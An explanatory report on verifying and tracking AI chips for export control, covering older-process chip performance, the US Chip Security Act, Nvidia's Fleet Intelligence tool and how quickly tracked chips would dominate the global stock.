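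Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) cites two people with direct knowledge who said that Google tracks the location of its in-house AI chips, and others in its data centres, for security purposes. Tracking therefore seems practical for a very large fleet that includes custom chips. But Google has good reason to collect accurate data for its own use, and an inspector would need some assurance that the company was passing on the same data.

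### Could older factories make competitive chips?

Counting wafers is easiest if only the most advanced production lines can make useful AI chips. *Defying Moore*, a study in *Communications of the ACM*, casts doubt on that assumption. It estimates how much a designer loses by using a 12 nm process, which several companies besides TSMC can run.

Moving a large chip from 12 nm to 3 nm makes room for about 6.7 times as much arithmetic circuitry, and the circuits can switch about 2.2 times as fast. Arithmetic therefore becomes 14.5 times as fast. Memory bandwidth stays the same in the study's model, because even older processes can connect to fast memory. The overall gain depends on what the chip spends its time on:

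speedup = 1 ÷ (*b* + *c* ÷ 14.5 + *d* ÷ *s*)

Here *b*, *c* and *d* are the shares of time limited by memory bandwidth, arithmetic and other delays, and *s* is the speedup for the other delays. For large language models, the study uses shares of 26%, 64% and 10%. If *s* is 2.6, the square root of 6.7, the result is 1 ÷ (0.26 + 0.044 + 0.038), or about 2.9.

That figure depends on the workload. The study also measured how Nvidia's V100, a 12 nm GPU, spent its time while training several kinds of model. With those measurements, the formula gives a speedup of 3.2× for BERT, an early language model, and about 4.5× for speech recognition. A job that spent 95% of its time on arithmetic would have a speedup of 8.7×. Older factories are therefore a greater handicap for training that keeps the arithmetic units busy than for generating text, where memory is usually the limit.

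Better design could make up for the older process. Dally attributed far more of Nvidia's past progress to design than to manufacturing. The study describes a 12 nm chip called Galileo, which omits the 64-bit arithmetic and large register files of a GPU. Its small programmable cores send data to the parts of the chip that will need it, which avoids the extra traffic of those parts requesting it. In the study's modelling, Galileo outperforms Nvidia's 7 nm A100 and 5 nm H100. But nobody has shown this with a finished chip, and the comparison covers a single machine rather than a large training cluster. Nvidia has since moved on to Blackwell and Rubin. A designer with access to 3 nm could also copy Galileo's ideas and keep the manufacturing advantage.

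The study's prices suggest that the extra silicon would be affordable. A 3 nm wafer costs 2.62 times as much as a 12 nm wafer, so if 2.9 chips at 12 nm replace one at 3 nm, and the same share of chips works at both nodes, the silicon costs only about 11% more. Power and memory are bigger obstacles. The same circuit uses about 2.3 times as much power at 12 nm, and if each 12 nm chip has as much memory as the 3 nm chip, the owner needs 2.9 times as much HBM.

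Making specialized AI chips on older processes would therefore weaken controls on advanced factories more than controls on memory. It would also make factory records harder to use, since 12 nm lines produce many non-AI chips. An inspector would have to know which designs were AI accelerators, not just how many advanced wafers a company had bought.

### The Chip Security Act

The U.S. Congress has been working on a tracking rule that would apply to any company's chips. Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist, told Reuters in May 2025 that much of the technology needed for tracking was already in Nvidia's products. Nvidia had publicly claimed that it couldn't track chips after selling them. Foster wanted regulators to require location checks within six months and to stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

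The Chip Security Act, introduced that month, focused on tracking. Later versions let the Commerce Department choose among methods. The table lists the options in a June 2026 text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), and the final option in an earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025).

| Option | Does it depend on the chip's design? | Main weakness |
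|---|---|---|
| Periodic audits or inventories on site | Very little | Owners may know when to expect them |
| Periodic statements by a US-based or otherwise reliable company | No | The company may be vouching for its own chips |
| Timing signals between a chip and a trusted server | Yes, if the chip needs a protected key | The chip needs a connection to the server |
| Other methods that establish location with "significant confidence" | Varies | Varies |

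The bill calls the company statements "attestations", but they are not cryptographic. A US company can use this option if it certifies that it keeps secure and continuous control of its chips, including their repair and disposal. Google could probably meet that condition for TPUs in its foreign data centres. The bill would then let some of the companies with the most chips vouch for themselves, although the Commerce Department could ask for stronger methods where it saw a higher risk of smuggling.

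*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the Act's "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced, so owners could move incriminating hardware before the inspectors arrive. Rehman has no legal training, but the Act's wording supports the point.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) identifies chips by export class. It covers classes 3A090 and 3A001.z for chips, and 4A090 and 4A003.z for computers and other products. Because these classes depend on performance, a powerful chip from Google or Amazon would be covered, as one from Nvidia would. But the classes also miss powerful chips that the performance scores underrate. A tracking rule based on the limits in force in 2024 would have missed about a million H20s.

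The June text also excludes all chips in the United States and chips neither designed nor marketed for AI data centres. It doesn't direct the Commerce Department to require a "kill switch", or any location check that needs a physical change to the hardware. Factories that only make other companies' designs would not have to add security features. But the department could require manufacturers to supply information for a register of exported chips, their locations and their users. Such a register could become a starting point for verifying a treaty, though the bill doesn't require one.

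### Industry's objections and Nvidia's tracking tool

Chip companies opposed the bill for most of its history. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2026), to which Nvidia belongs, objected in March to requiring "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" mechanisms on chips. Another trade group, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI, 2025), warned that Chinese companies could advertise their own chips as free of tracking. Companies that specialize in tracking sensitive shipments have an obvious commercial interest in the bill, and six of them backed it, according to an NBC News report quoted in Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*.

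Nvidia's engineers may have been less doubtful than its trade association. Foster said that when company representatives were asked in technical discussions whether they could implement the measures, they answered, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays this from *MIT Technology Review*. Foster also said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

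Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring tool for data centres introduced in 2025, makes Foster's account more believable. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the tool estimates GPU locations from server data and signal delays. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the tool so that US officials could audit their chips. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites in person. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, cites a Bloomberg report that describes the programme as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

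The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far. Even if all of them were B200s, they would make up only about 2% of the Nvidia computing power that Epoch AI counted for the end of 2025. The new requirement will raise that share, but it doesn't apply to Google or Microsoft.

Nvidia is well placed to enforce such rules because buyers want more chips than it can supply. It now asks neoclouds for customer lists before allocating GPUs, according to a report by The Information that Faisal (2026) describes in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. Buyers may also accept tracking if it makes exports easier. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a reseller with an office in Malaysia who would gladly use the tool if it helped customers get approval. If buyers could choose among many equally good suppliers, one company's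 conditions would have less effect, and a government would have to apply the same rules to every supplier.

### The defence bill

The Chip Security Act's supporters attached it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, gave it on December 3, 2026. At a Senate hearing the same day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

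A senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill on December 8. The bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and the House could vote on it within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). Another part of the bill, the MATCH Act, is meant to make allied governments tighten their own limits on selling chipmaking machines to China. That could slow the growth of suppliers outside the tracking scheme.

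Under a US tracking law, Commerce officials can set conditions on American chips, but they can't make a Chinese company like Huawei report on Chinese chips in China. The June text let officials waive the tracking requirements if, among other conditions, large numbers of untracked foreign chips made the requirements an undue burden on US companies. China's chips are about 5% of world capacity, so they leave only a modest gap in tracking for now. The gap will grow if other countries start buying Huawei chips to avoid tracking, as the industry group ITI warned.

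### How fast would tracked chips replace the rest?

Rapid growth means that new chips soon outnumber old ones. If capacity grows 3.3-fold a year and nobody retires the old chips, the share that dates from before a mandate is

1 ÷ 3.3ᵗ

after *t* years. It falls to 30% after one year and 9% after two. Having several suppliers complicates this, because some may comply late or never:

| Situation | Untracked after two years | Untracked after four years |
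|---|---|---|
| All suppliers comply from the start | 9% | 0.8% |
| Suppliers of 20% of new capacity start two years late | 27% | 2.5% |
| Suppliers of 5% of new capacity never comply | 14% | 5.8% |
| All comply, but capacity grows only 2.25-fold a year | 20% | 3.9% |

A delay by a company the size of Google would matter a lot at first, but later growth would mostly make up for it. A much smaller supplier that stayed outside the verification scheme would matter more in the long run.

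Developing verification mechanisms could take longer than replacing existing chips. *Defying Moore* puts the typical time to design a chip and get it working at about 18 months. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for developing on-chip verification mechanisms. If work started now and every new chip included the mechanisms as soon as they were ready, 91% of capacity would have them by some point between mid-2030 and late 2032. Even mid-2030 is well after 2027, when Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers.

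The Chip Security Act could work sooner, because its basic requirements don't need new hardware. The June text gave the Commerce Department a year to put them into effect. Rehman notes that the May 2025 version had allowed only 180 days. Stronger mechanisms could take four years, because the department would have up to two years to finish its first assessment and two more to impose any requirements.

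The longer tracking is delayed, the more untracked chips there will be. If the stock grows 3.3-fold a year, the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 would become about 218 million by the end of 2027, roughly when a law passed now would take effect. Two years later, those 218 million would be only 9% of the total, but there would still be as many of them. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s, less than a hundredth of 1% of those older chips. Turnover can therefore make it hard for a violator to match the largest AI projects without using tracked chips, but it can't rule out smaller secret training runs.

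Software such as Fleet Intelligence can work on some of the older chips, since many already contain the necessary keys. But the requirements in the June text apply when someone exports a chip or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip that is already abroad and stays with the same owner could remain untracked unless its manufacturer, its owner or the local government agreed to include it.
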